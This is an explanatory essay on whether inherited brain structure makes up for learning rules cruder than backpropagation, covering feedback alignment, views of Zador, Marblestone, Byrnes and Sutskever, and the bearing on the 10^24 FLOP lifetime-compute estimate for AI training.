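# Can evolved brain structure make up for imprecise synaptic learning, and what would that mean for estimates of AI training compute?

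## Credit assignment, inductive bias and the brain's lifetime compute

Brains learn largely by changing the strength of their synapses, the connections through which one neuron acts on another. Artificial neural networks learn in a loosely similar way, by adjusting the numerical weights that connect their simple units. Almost every leading network learns by backpropagation, which calculates exactly how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Nobody yet knows the precise rule that brains use, as Etter (2025) points out in *The brain as a blueprint*. Most of the candidates that real neurons could plausibly carry out give a synapse a rougher signal than backpropagation gives a weight.

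A rougher learning signal should slow learning, yet people learn from far less data than machines do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or some 60 million by the age of five. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and DeepMind's Chinchilla trained on about a trillion. Those training sets are up to 100,000 times larger than a child's input, and at least 1,000 times larger than that of the most literate adults. The gap has not closed since. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimated that children's early input is $10^7$ to $10^8$ words, while modern language models often train on $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$.

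Evolution is an obvious possible explanation for the gap between children and models. Frank lists it first of three, because natural selection shaped human brains before they received any data. But the word counts don't establish this, since they leave out everything a child sees and touches. Frank's other two explanations are that sensory richness and the social, interactive character of the speech children hear. Frank adds that some of the apparent difference may come from testing children on simpler tasks than models. The gap is real, but it is unclear how much of it evolution accounts for, or what the answer would imply for the compute needed to build a machine that learns as well as a person.

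### Credit assignment in a two-layer network

Credit assignment means working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error or a success. This is hard because the effect of an early neuron depends on all the connections and activity downstream of it, as Ororbia (2023) explains in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of learning rules that neurons might use.

Two layers of weights are enough to show the problem. The input $\mathbf{x}$ (the pixels of an image, say) passes through weights $W_1$ to a middle or "hidden" layer, and the hidden activity $\mathbf{h}$ passes through weights $W_2$ to the output:

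$$\mathbf{h} = \phi(W_1\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{o} = W_2\mathbf{h}$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its activity. A common choice leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Let $\mathbf{e}$ be the error at the output, meaning what the network produced minus what it should have produced. Fixing $W_2$ is easy, because each of its weights feeds directly into an output whose error anyone can read off. The change is proportional to $-\mathbf{e}\mathbf{h}^T$: error at one end of the connection times activity at the other. The hidden units are harder, since no target exists for them. Backpropagation derives an error for them with the chain rule of calculus:

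$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = (W_2^T\mathbf{e}) \odot \phi'(W_1\mathbf{x})$$

$W_2^T$ is the transpose of the forward weights, the same numbers used in the opposite direction. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function, which is zero for a silent unit under the common choice above. The change to $W_1$ is proportional to $-\boldsymbol{\delta}\mathbf{x}^T$. In a deeper network, the same step repeats layer by layer back to the input.

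For example, suppose an active hidden unit connects to two outputs with weights 0.5 and −2, and the first output is too high by 0.1 and the second by 0.3. The hidden unit's error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + (-2) \times 0.3 = -0.55$. The minus sign means that more activity in this unit would have reduced the total error, so the weights that drive it should increase. Calculating the correct sign required knowing both forward weights.

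### Why neurons struggle with weight transport

Neurons seem to have no way of getting that knowledge. The strength of a connection is set at the synapse, at the far end of the sending neuron's axon, and signals cross most synapses in only one direction. The theorist Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) considered possible solutions in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. Information could travel back along the axon, as Francis Crick noted that backpropagation seems to require, but transport in that direction is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Errors could instead return through separate feedback neurons, but their synapses would have to equal the forward ones and stay equal as learning changed them. The brain has many two-way connections between areas, but neuroscientists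 do not believe they match that precisely.

A rule at the other extreme needs no such knowledge. The brain broadcasts one reward signal to many neurons, and each synapse changes according to how its activity correlated with reward. This works, but poorly in large networks, because the estimate of each neuron's contribution gets noisier as the number of neurons grows.

Lillicrap and colleagues proposed something in between, which they called feedback alignment. It replaces the transpose with a fixed matrix $B$ of random numbers:

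$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_{FA} = (B\mathbf{e}) \odot \phi'(W_1\mathbf{x})$$

Nothing else in the algorithm changes. At first sight this should fail. If the random feedback weights in the small case above happened to be 1 and 0.4, the hidden unit would receive $0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22$ instead of −0.55, and its weights would move the wrong way. But the feedback does not have to be exact to be useful. It is enough that, on average,

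$$\mathbf{e}^T W_2 B\,\mathbf{e} > 0$$

which says that the signal $B\mathbf{e}$ points within 90 degrees of backpropagation's signal $W_2^T\mathbf{e}$. Small steps in such a direction still reduce the error.

When training starts, the angle is about 90 degrees, so the feedback is useless. The angle then shrinks, even though $B$ never changes, because the forward weights come to match the feedback. Each change to $W_1$ contains $B\mathbf{e}$, so information about $B$ builds up in $W_1$. The changes to $W_2$ depend on the hidden activity, which depends on $W_1$, so the information also reaches $W_2$ and pushes it towards the transpose of $B$. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training $W_1$ with $W_2$ frozen, then $W_2$ with $W_1$ frozen, then $W_1$ again. Learning in the hidden layer became effective only in the last phase.

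Feedback alignment is the standard example of approximate credit assignment, the family of rules whose weight changes only partly follow the exact gradient (the full set of slopes that backpropagation computes). Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that it matches backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits but does poorly on hard visual tasks. They got close to backpropagation with circuits that learn their feedback weights instead of leaving them random. Feedback alignment also requires the network to use some of its experience to acquire the alignment, and Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024) point out in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport* that this fits badly with young brains, which learn from very little.

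It is uncertain how crude the brain's learning signal is, but recent evidence suggests it is less crude than many neuroscientists assumed. In an experiment by Mark Harnett's group, published in *Nature* and reported by MIT in March 2026, mice learned to control a display through a brain-computer interface. The researchers picked eight to ten neurons and gave the mouse a sugary reward when some became more active and others less, so they knew which way each neuron ought to change. The mice learned the task within a week. The two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that take in input, and when the team suppressed those signals, the mice failed to learn.

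This is good evidence against the view that the cortex has only a broadcast reward to learn from, but it falls well short of showing backpropagation. The chosen neurons drove the display directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones, and a signal with the right sign for each neuron is compatible with a fairly loose approximation to the gradient. However, *Backpropagation and the brain*, by Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, argued that evolution would probably have favoured getting as near as possible to true gradients, in a passage quoted by Yuan (2020) in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the brain's learning is cruder than backpropagation, but this has not been established.

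### Inductive bias, and where evolution could put it

How well a learner does depends on more than its error signal. Suppose it has seen that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Doubling fits these cases, but so do infinitely many other rules that give different answers for 4, so the learner needs some basis besides the data for choosing among them. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias", defining it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). It is now usually called inductive bias, and covers anything that makes a learner favour some solutions before it sees data.

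*How to Shift Bias* distinguishes the strength of such a bias from its correctness. A strong bias limits the learner to relatively few concepts, and a correct one lets it select the true concept. A learner with a strong, correct bias should succeed with few examples. If the bias is strong but incorrect, more data may never help, because the bias may rule out the right answer.

Evolution could have built an inductive bias into the brain's wiring, objectives or developmental timetable. (Here, "prior" refers only to such inherited biases.) Wiring includes both which neurons connect and how strong the synapses are at the start. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which forecasts how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, suggests that babies may be born with an intuitive grasp of what faces look like, of the structure of language,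 or of the fact that objects have edges. Objectives are what the brain treats as reward or error. An infant that finds faces rewarding to look at will soon see many of them, and will learn what they look like without any inborn knowledge of them. The timetable is the order in which circuits mature and experience arrives. It starts before birth, when spontaneous activity in the visual, auditory and sensorimotor systems refines their connections.

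All of these could in principle make up for a poor error signal, in different ways. If the wiring mostly works already, fewer synapses need any signal. Feedback paths that start out matched to the forward ones would improve the signal itself. A well-chosen reward changes what the brain learns about without changing the learning rule.

### Two loops of learning

Evolution and individual learning can be treated as two nested loops. The inner loop is the learning within one lifetime, or within one training run of a machine. The outer loop is a slower search across many lifetimes or runs that changes each inner loop's starting conditions. In animals, the inner loop adjusts synapses and the outer loop adjusts genomes. What an animal has learned in its synapses is lost when it dies, but its offspring inherit genes, and with them the wiring, rewards and developmental timetable those genes produce.

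Machine-learning researchers build outer loops on purpose. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) mathematically analyses a learner that faces many related tasks and searches for a set of candidate solutions large enough to contain good answers but small enough to learn from modest data. Under certain restrictions, a set that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment. Applied to evolution, this suggests that inherited priors are more likely to help with skills like those human ancestors needed, such as recognising objects, than with algebra.

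Evolution, the outer loop, has a very poor teaching signal. Selection depends on whether a whole animal reproduces, which doesn't show which gene or circuit was responsible. But evolution operated at a large scale. Cotra roughly estimates that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about $10^{41}$ operations in total.

### Deriving the figure of $10^{24}$

The corresponding figure for the inner loop is lifetime compute, the number of operations that one human brain performs while growing up. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. Cotra multiplies a rate by a duration:

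$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra takes the time from infancy to peak productivity to be about 32 years, or a billion seconds. Stopping at age 18 instead would reduce the total by less than half, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate.

The rate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which uses four methods of estimation and draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gives most weight to the method that estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each handles 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which makes $10^{13}$ to $2 \times 10^{15}$ synaptic events per second. The compute required then depends on how many operations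 it takes to model each event and on what else in the neuron matters. Carlsmith finds a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second plausible. Carlsmith uses the other three methods mainly as checks. One scales up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or visual cortex, one sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy use and the physics of computation, and one starts from the brain's communication bandwidth.

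Carlsmith's personal judgment is that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than $10^{21}$ is below 10%. Over a billion seconds, the plausible range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second becomes $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP for a lifetime, and $10^{21}$ FLOP per second becomes $10^{30}$ FLOP. The familiar lifetime estimate of $10^{24}$ FLOP is therefore the middle of a range at least four orders of magnitude wide.

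Several of Carlsmith's caveats also apply to the lifetime figure. The estimates concern how much computation would suffice, which is easier to argue for than how much is necessary. The experts were not a representative sample, and the selection process may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, stresses that neuroscience has no consensus on the question. The count also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does. It covers everything a brain does in 32 years, including walking and breathing, without separating out learning.

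### Two separate questions

Even if the brain's inherited priors compensate for a learning rule weaker than backpropagation, it does not follow that $10^{24}$ FLOP understates what a machine without those priors would need. A machine that learns by backpropagation should need more computation than a brain uses in a lifetime because it lacks the priors, but less because it has a better learning rule. The net effect depends on the size of each difference and on how easily engineers can supply the missing priors by design or by training.

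Brains might instead learn by something nearly as good as backpropagation and still depend heavily on inherited priors. Those priors would then not be compensating for a weak learning rule, but $10^{24}$ would still be too low as an estimate of training compute. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by a median factor of about 1,000 to estimate the compute needed to train a machine. Inherited priors were only one of four reasons for this increase, and the weakness of the brain's learning rule was not among the others.

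## The view that evolution makes up for a weak learning rule

The compensation view holds that brains assign credit less accurately than backpropagation does and that inherited priors make up the difference. Researchers rarely defend both claims together. Those who stress innate wiring often say little about the learning rule, and the best anatomical evidence for imprecise learning rules comes from small brains such as the fruit fly's. The strongest case for the view therefore combines arguments from several researchers, who disagree about where evolved knowledge is stored.

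### Animals with no time to learn

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. Zador first notes that one system for answering questions about images was trained on more than $10^7$ labelled examples, meaning examples that come with the right answer attached. A year has about $3 \times 10^7$ seconds, so a child would need a labelled example every three seconds, day and night, to get as many in a year, and children clearly don't learn to see that way.

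The usual reply is that children learn without labels, from what they see and hear. Zador grants that evolution may have found a better algorithm for this than any yet known, but many animals have little time to use one. They function well after $10^5$ to $10^6$ seconds of life (about 1 to 12 days), and some need less. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Some innate behaviour is also elaborate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents.

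Natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. Species X has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while species Y has 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. X outcompetes Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. The result can change if learning leads to better adult performance, as it may when the environment varies within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

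Zador therefore expects a mixture of innate circuits and learning, in which the circuits allow animals to learn quickly. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, though they must learn the layout of each new place. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces on first exposure, but every monkey has to learn to recognize individual faces. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas may likewise let children quickly learn the grammar and vocabulary of any particular language.

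If this is right, training a network from random weights is not comparable to an animal's learning. The network has to find the regularities that evolution found as well as those an animal learns in its lifetime, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as supervised learning. The nearest equivalent to inheritance in machine learning is transfer learning, in which engineers take a network trained for one task, such as telling elephants from giraffes, and use its weights as the starting point for another, such as telling trees from cars. But transfer learning passes on most or all of the weights, while an animal passes on only its genome. A mammal's genome is far too small to list every connection, so it has to encode rules for wiring. Zador thinks this limit may be an advantage, because rules that fit in the genome are likely to be generic. For example,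 visual cortex is wired much like auditory cortex. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) still describes evolution in these terms and cites work in which similar compression helps artificial networks.

Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old's language, reasoning or common sense, which is no longer true. In *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that until ChatGPT came out, he had insisted that a language model with no grounding in the physical world would never be any good. But the 2019 argument about data still holds, because language models need far more text than a child hears. In a later essay for The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador attributes that gap to what animals inherit.

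None of this requires the brain's learning rule to be weak. In slides for a talk, *Critique of Pure Learning*, Zador writes that "Animal learning is no better than machine learning" and notes that experimenters have to train laboratory animals in careful steps suited to the species' innate behavior. A colt would have only a few hours to learn to walk even if its neurons could run backpropagation exactly.

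### How wiring could rescue a crude rule

Raman and O'Leary (2021) argue in *Frozen algorithms* that the right circuit architecture could let even a crude synaptic rule learn efficiently, a connection Zador does not make.

The broadcast-reward rule described earlier has a simple version: change all $N$ synapses slightly at random, keep the changes if behaviour improves, and reverse them if it gets worse. On average such a step does reduce the error, but only just. On a scale where a step straight down the gradient scores 1, its expected alignment is

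$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

This is about 0.08 with 100 synapses, 0.008 with 10,000, and 0.00008 with 100 million. Nearly all of each step is noise, which tends to undo what a partly trained network has learned.

Wiring can improve alignment by dividing up the work. Suppose that four separate circuits control four independent aspects of a movement, and each receives its own error signal. Each signal then instructs a quarter as many synapses as a single shared signal would, so the alignment doubles. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain, seems to have this design. It has 15 compartments, each with its own types of dopamine neuron and output neuron. Flies need different groups of dopamine neurons to associate an odour with fructose and with aspartic acid, even though both lessons make them approach the odour.

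A circuit can also have more neurons than its task needs. In earlier mathematical work, Raman and O'Leary found that extra neurons can make performance more sensitive to changes in the right direction without making it more fragile to changes in the wrong ones, which lets a noisy rule learn faster in a bigger network. Extra neurons don't help the keep-or-reverse rule in this way, because its alignment falls too quickly as the network grows. They could help rules that approximate backpropagation, such as feedback alignment, though perhaps only in extremely large networks.

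This is the strict form of the compensation view, but it is mostly theory, and much of the anatomical evidence for it comes from insects. It also gives weak support to the argument that $10^{24}$ FLOP is too low. If a brain makes up for a crude learning rule with extra neurons, lifetime compute already includes the work those neurons do.

### Evolved objectives and the spider

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, suspects that most of what evolution passes on to the brain is in its learning objectives. In Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggested that the cortex may use "crappy versions of backprop" to learn predictions through a few layers. Machine learning tends to use mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next word.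 Marblestone's hunch is that evolution produced many complicated ones, which differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. The cortex itself would hold little inherited knowledge, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Patel compared a reward function to a line of computer code, and a thousand such lines would take up little of the genome.

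The idea goes back at least to *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), which describes how a crude innate rule could train a good detector. A rough rule for "face" is two dark dots above a horizontal line, a pattern that attracts babies from birth. The rule finds enough real faces to train a learner that uses much finer cues. Shimon Ullman and colleagues built a similar computer model for hands. A simple motion detector picks out things that make other things move, which are often hands, and these examples train a system to recognise hands by how they look. The learned detector can outperform the innate one because it uses different cues, and because several imperfect detectors can correct one another.

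The spider example applies the same idea to fear. Suppose circuits beneath the cortex, in the brainstem and hypothalamus, produce a flinch whenever something small, dark and high-contrast moves quickly towards the body. This reflex alone can't respond when a friend says there is a spider on your back. But another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active elsewhere in the brain up to a few seconds earlier. Every flinch is a training example, and inputs that help the prediction keep their influence while the others lose it.

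Those inputs include concepts that the cortex has learned. The neurons that represent "spider" predict flinches well, and they also fire when the person hears the word or sees a book about spiders. The predictor can therefore respond in situations that the reflex could never detect. Marblestone uses this mechanism, which he takes from Byrnes, to explain how people can feel shame in front of an eminent scientist, although no gene could specify what a scientist is.

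The example shows how evolution could direct a good learner, but it is much weaker evidence that evolution could make up for a weak one. The flinch predictor resembles $W_2$, the easy case in the two-layer network described earlier. Even a crude rule could train it, since either a flinch follows or it doesn't. The difficult part corresponds to $W_1$, the cortical features that bring a picture, a word and a crawling sensation together under one concept. The generalisation comes from those features, and some learning rule has to build them. Marblestone told Patel that the generalisation comes from "a powerful learning algorithm" in the cortex and related areas. The 2016 paper also attributes powerful credit assignment to the brain.

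Evolved objectives might still make credit assignment easier. If each area of cortex has its own target, errors need to travel back through only a few layers, so a poor approximation to backpropagation should lose less accuracy. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that some brain structures may avoid long chains of credit assignment by optimising locally.

In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" but gives evidence for it. Young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal. This is good evidence that a brain can produce its own training signals and change them to suit the occasion. Marblestone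 also cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, which found disproportionately many distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that evolution concentrated its detailed instructions there, but a count of cell types can't show that the instructions define objectives.

### What each version predicts

Most of the familiar evidence does not show whether priors are mainly in the starting weights, the objectives or the timetable. For example, fostered deer mice may inherit a circuit for digging a particular burrow, but they may equally inherit a liking for long tunnels and learn how to dig them.

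If the priors are mainly in the weights, newborn animals should perform well before they have any relevant experience, and withholding that experience should do little harm at first. An artificial network with suitable starting weights should need only small corrections, so a cruder learning rule should work nearly as well as backpropagation. The advantage of starting with such weights should shrink on tasks unlike those the animal's ancestors faced.

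If evolution's contributions to learning are mainly in the objectives, the newborn cortex should be nearly useless, while reflexes and attention already show sharp preferences. Species with similar cortex should learn different things. Marblestone's example is that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. An animal with an innate signal disabled should still learn, but learn the wrong things. A network with random starting weights and the right objectives should learn much more from a child's experience than one that only predicts its next input.

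If the timetable matters most, changing only the order of experiences should reduce learning. Zador defended this version of the view to Middlebrooks using the example of dogs. A Chihuahua weighs a few pounds and a Great Dane up to 200, yet the two can interbreed, so nearly the same genetic instructions must build both brains. Both learn to walk and run within months. When Zador's laboratory trained simulated agents to control a body and then changed the body by 10% or 20%, the agents failed. Zador guesses that development works as a curriculum, with the solution to each problem laying the foundation for the next. The test would be whether an agent can learn a series of ten or twenty sub-skills in less total time than it needs to learn the final skill directly. Zador had made no progress on this by 2024.

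Curricula have a poor reputation in machine learning because engineers could often train on the whole task in the time it takes to find a good curriculum. Zador argues that a curriculum is worth finding when the same problem recurs with slightly different bodies and brains, as it does in every generation of animals.

### From spiders to algebra

A spider that hunts from birth shows that a genome can specify a skill, but not that inherited priors explain how a person learns chemistry. Zador accepts that people are unusual, and told Middlebrooks that "Humans are always the exception." They stay immature for longer than perhaps any other animal. In the comparison of species X and Y, humans look most like a species that starts far behind and reaches a higher level through learning, which is the case where learning matters most. The view has even more trouble explaining how people learn school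 subjects such as algebra, where inherited priors should help least, an objection that the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has pressed.

One answer is that new skills reuse old ones. Zador was teaching a 14-year-old to drive at the time of the interview, and saw dramatic improvement in half a dozen outings. On this account, driving is easy to learn because people already know how to make sense of a visual scene. That is surely part of the explanation, but a 14-year-old's vision comes from 14 years of experience as well as evolution, so the example doesn't show how much each contributes.

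Zador also argues that abstract thought is a small addition to a very old foundation. Vertebrates emerged about 500 million years ago and modern humans only a few hundred thousand years ago, so reasoning and language may be relatively easy to acquire once that foundation exists. But language models learned to reason from text without inheriting such a foundation, so it evidently isn't necessary, though it may be why people need so much less data.

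In the *Critique of Pure Learning* slides, Zador also suggests that humans may not learn much better than other apes and may owe their success to culture. Humans have existed for more than 100,000 years but began to flourish only recently. Speech and writing let them pass on far more information than fits in a genome, and Zador calls what people gain this way better priors. But each child has to learn these things through experience, so they are not priors in the sense that matters here. The better lessons that culture provides can explain why a modern student knows more than a Stone Age one, but not why either could learn from so few examples.

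The most promising answer comes from Zador's 2019 paper. If the genome can encode only generic rules, what people inherit should help with a wide range of tasks, including ones that no ancestor faced. Zador includes rules for how synapses change as well as how neurons connect. But a brain that inherited such rules would simply be a good general learner. The better this answer explains how people learn algebra, the harder it becomes to distinguish the compensation view from the strong-learner view, which holds that people learn well mainly because their general method of learning is good.

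## The view that human learning is strong in itself

The strong-learner view starts from the skills that give the compensation view the most trouble. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the case for it in November 2025 in conversation with Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever grants that evolution probably gave people a lot for vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. By the age of five, Sutskever could recognise cars well enough to drive, after a life spent mostly in one house, and evolution may explain that too. But Sutskever doubts that it explains mathematics or coding. The argument runs roughly as follows:

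1. People learn mathematics and coding reliably, from much less practice than a model needs.
2. Neither skill existed until recently, so natural selection had no chance to build a prior for it.
3. If a learner does well at something for which it has no special prior, its general way of learning probably deserves the credit.
4. So people may "just have better machine learning, period."

Patel acknowledged that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but distinguished performing well from learning well. Earlier in the interview, while discussing why models do better on tests than in practical use, Sutskever had compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career, and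 Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. His argument is about how much a learner gets out of each example, so a model that outperforms mathematicians after reading most of what they have written is not a counterexample.

Sutskever would not say exactly what the better method is, because AI companies no longer discuss such ideas freely, but he did discuss one ingredient, the value function. This is a learner's running estimate of how well things are going, which lets it learn before the final result arrives. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Likewise, a teenager learning to drive senses immediately how badly it is going, and is ready to drive after about ten hours. Sutskever suspects that evolution hardcoded part of this function through the emotions. He cites a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and could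 still talk and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions.

The strong-learner view can be true even if evolution matters, as long as what people inherit is mostly a good way of learning anything. The phrase "better machine learning" can also cover objectives, wiring and how a learner uses its own mistakes, so the argument could succeed even if the brain's credit assignment were poor.

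### New skills in old parts of the brain

The argument is easiest to challenge where it infers that no inherited prior helps with a skill because the skill is recent. Reading and mathematics are too new for evolution to have built circuits for them, but the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that cultural inventions take over older brain systems, which they called neuronal recycling. *A cultural side effect* explains that each invention must find a "neuronal niche", an existing system that is close enough to the new function and plastic enough to take it on.

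Reading seems to reuse a part of the left visual system that otherwise helps to recognise objects and faces, and it appears to compete with them for space. According to a review, *From Action to Cognition*, illiterate adults' brains respond to faces about equally in both hemispheres, while literate adults' brains respond more strongly in the right, as if words had displaced faces from the left. Arithmetic also shows signs of reusing a system that serves another purpose. People tend to overestimate the results of additions and underestimate those of subtractions. *Evidence for a visuospatial bias in decimal number comparison* links these errors to a network in the parietal lobe that keeps track of space when the eyes move. Adding shifts people's responses to the right, and subtracting shifts them to the left.

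This weakens Sutskever's argument, though less than it seems to, since a child learning to read or add isn't starting with cortex that has no relevant abilities. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* argues that every cultural invention must encroach on brain areas that once did something else. If so, we can't infer much about how much useful knowledge an area inherited from the fact that a new skill uses it. The same paper makes a riskier prediction, that how people acquire such inventions and which areas they use should vary only within limits across cultures, and reports that this largely holds for writing and arithmetic. This is evidence that inherited structure constrains learning, but not that it makes learning fast.

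The older ability may also be learned. Primates seem to have a system in the parietal lobe that represents approximate quantity, and exact arithmetic may build on it. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of monkeys, notes that similar representations of number appear in artificial networks trained on other visual tasks. So the sense of quantity that a child reuses for arithmetic may be something a general learner picked up from looking at the world.

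Sutskever's argument also leaves out the help that learners get from culture. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* argues that innate number systems can't explain arithmetic without language and other cultural influences, because numerical ability varies greatly between cultures. Notation and teaching methods also had to suit human learners to spread. A child's mathematics lessons are therefore unusually good training data, which generations of teachers have refined for brains like the child's.

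However, language models train on the same textbooks and far more of them, so good lessons can't explain the whole difference. Models mostly miss the live part of teaching. Patel pointed out that Sutskever can mentor researchers by showing them code and talking through ideas, without devising a checkable reward for each step. But only a very good learner can pick up a way of thinking from a few conversations, so mentoring is as much an example of what the strong-learner view is meant to explain as an alternative to that view.

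### Byrnes: most of the brain learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes goes further than Sutskever in one respect. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that the early outputs of the cortex, the striatum (a deep structure involved in learning from reward) and the cerebellum help the animal no more often than chance would, and that these regions improve only through learning within its lifetime. They make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The hypothalamus and brainstem, in contrast, are largely innate and work from birth.

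In Byrnes's view, the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, which can change with age, so he is not describing a blank slate. A comparable case is a deep network with random starting weights, which may have an elaborate architecture and a strong inductive bias but can't do anything useful before training.

Zador, who also emphasizes rules over detailed wiring, discusses innate and learned behaviour for the brain as a whole. Byrnes objects that this ignores the possibility that the cortex and brainstem are completely different in this respect, and also rejects the popular comparison of evolution to pretraining. Byrnes argues that animals that perform well at birth do so with their brainstems. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving bird, and connects directly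 to a circuit for running away. *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, explains that the genome could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex because the cortex finds its own patterns in what the animal sees, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a bird.

Byrnes also differs from Sutskever, who thinks evolution may have given people an "unbelievable prior" for old skills such as movement. Byrnes thinks the cortex that will handle vision starts with no more built-in knowledge than the cortex that will handle algebra. In this view, evolution helps mainly by steering learning, through rewards and mechanisms such as one in the brainstem that draws newborns' attention to faces. This is close to Marblestone's idea of evolved objectives. Still, Byrnes makes a version of the argument from recent skills, pointing out that human brains invented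 quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors dealt with. Byrnes can see how a learning algorithm built on general regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things, might eventually do this, but not how a complicated collection of special-purpose tricks could.

Byrnes offers four kinds of evidence, and they are not equally strong.

Some developmental scientists think that the brainstem and other structures beneath the cortex control most of what newborns do. A 2023 paper that Byrnes cites found that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges over the first year and beyond. This is the most direct support for this view, but the data are hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues after an adult does so are imitating, since flashing lights and bursts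 of music may produce the same response. A three-month-old has also already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

Further evidence is that the cortex looks similar everywhere, though different parts handle vision, language and planning. One learning algorithm with different inputs and training signals could produce that variety, just as engineers train similar networks to generate text, images or robot movements. If the areas shared an algorithm but did not learn their functions, their differences would be hard to explain.

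*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews new data on this question. Marblestone cited a cell atlas for the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Such atlases also show that the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest local variations, and that neuron numbers in these areas can grow enormously while the number of types hardly changes. Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's own division into learning and steering systems, so their interpretation is not independent confirmation, but the cell counts are independent evidence. The counts are much better evidence that the cortex shares one design than that it starts out useless, because two areas with identical cell types could still inherit different connections.

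A more specific argument is that some of the brain's wiring may be random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in many arbitrary combinations, and similar cells occur in the hippocampus and parts of the cortex. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections at the equivalent stage, which suggests that the details are random. If so, evolution could not have preset the right weights for the neurons that receive these mixed signals, so those neurons have to learn what the signals mean. But this applies only to circuits downstream of such a stage, and the evidence for randomness is best in flies.

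Byrnes's main reason is that, over years of assuming these regions learn from scratch, he has found good explanations of psychology and neuroscience that fit. That experience reasonably supports his own confidence, but it is harder for others to check and gives them little reason to share it.

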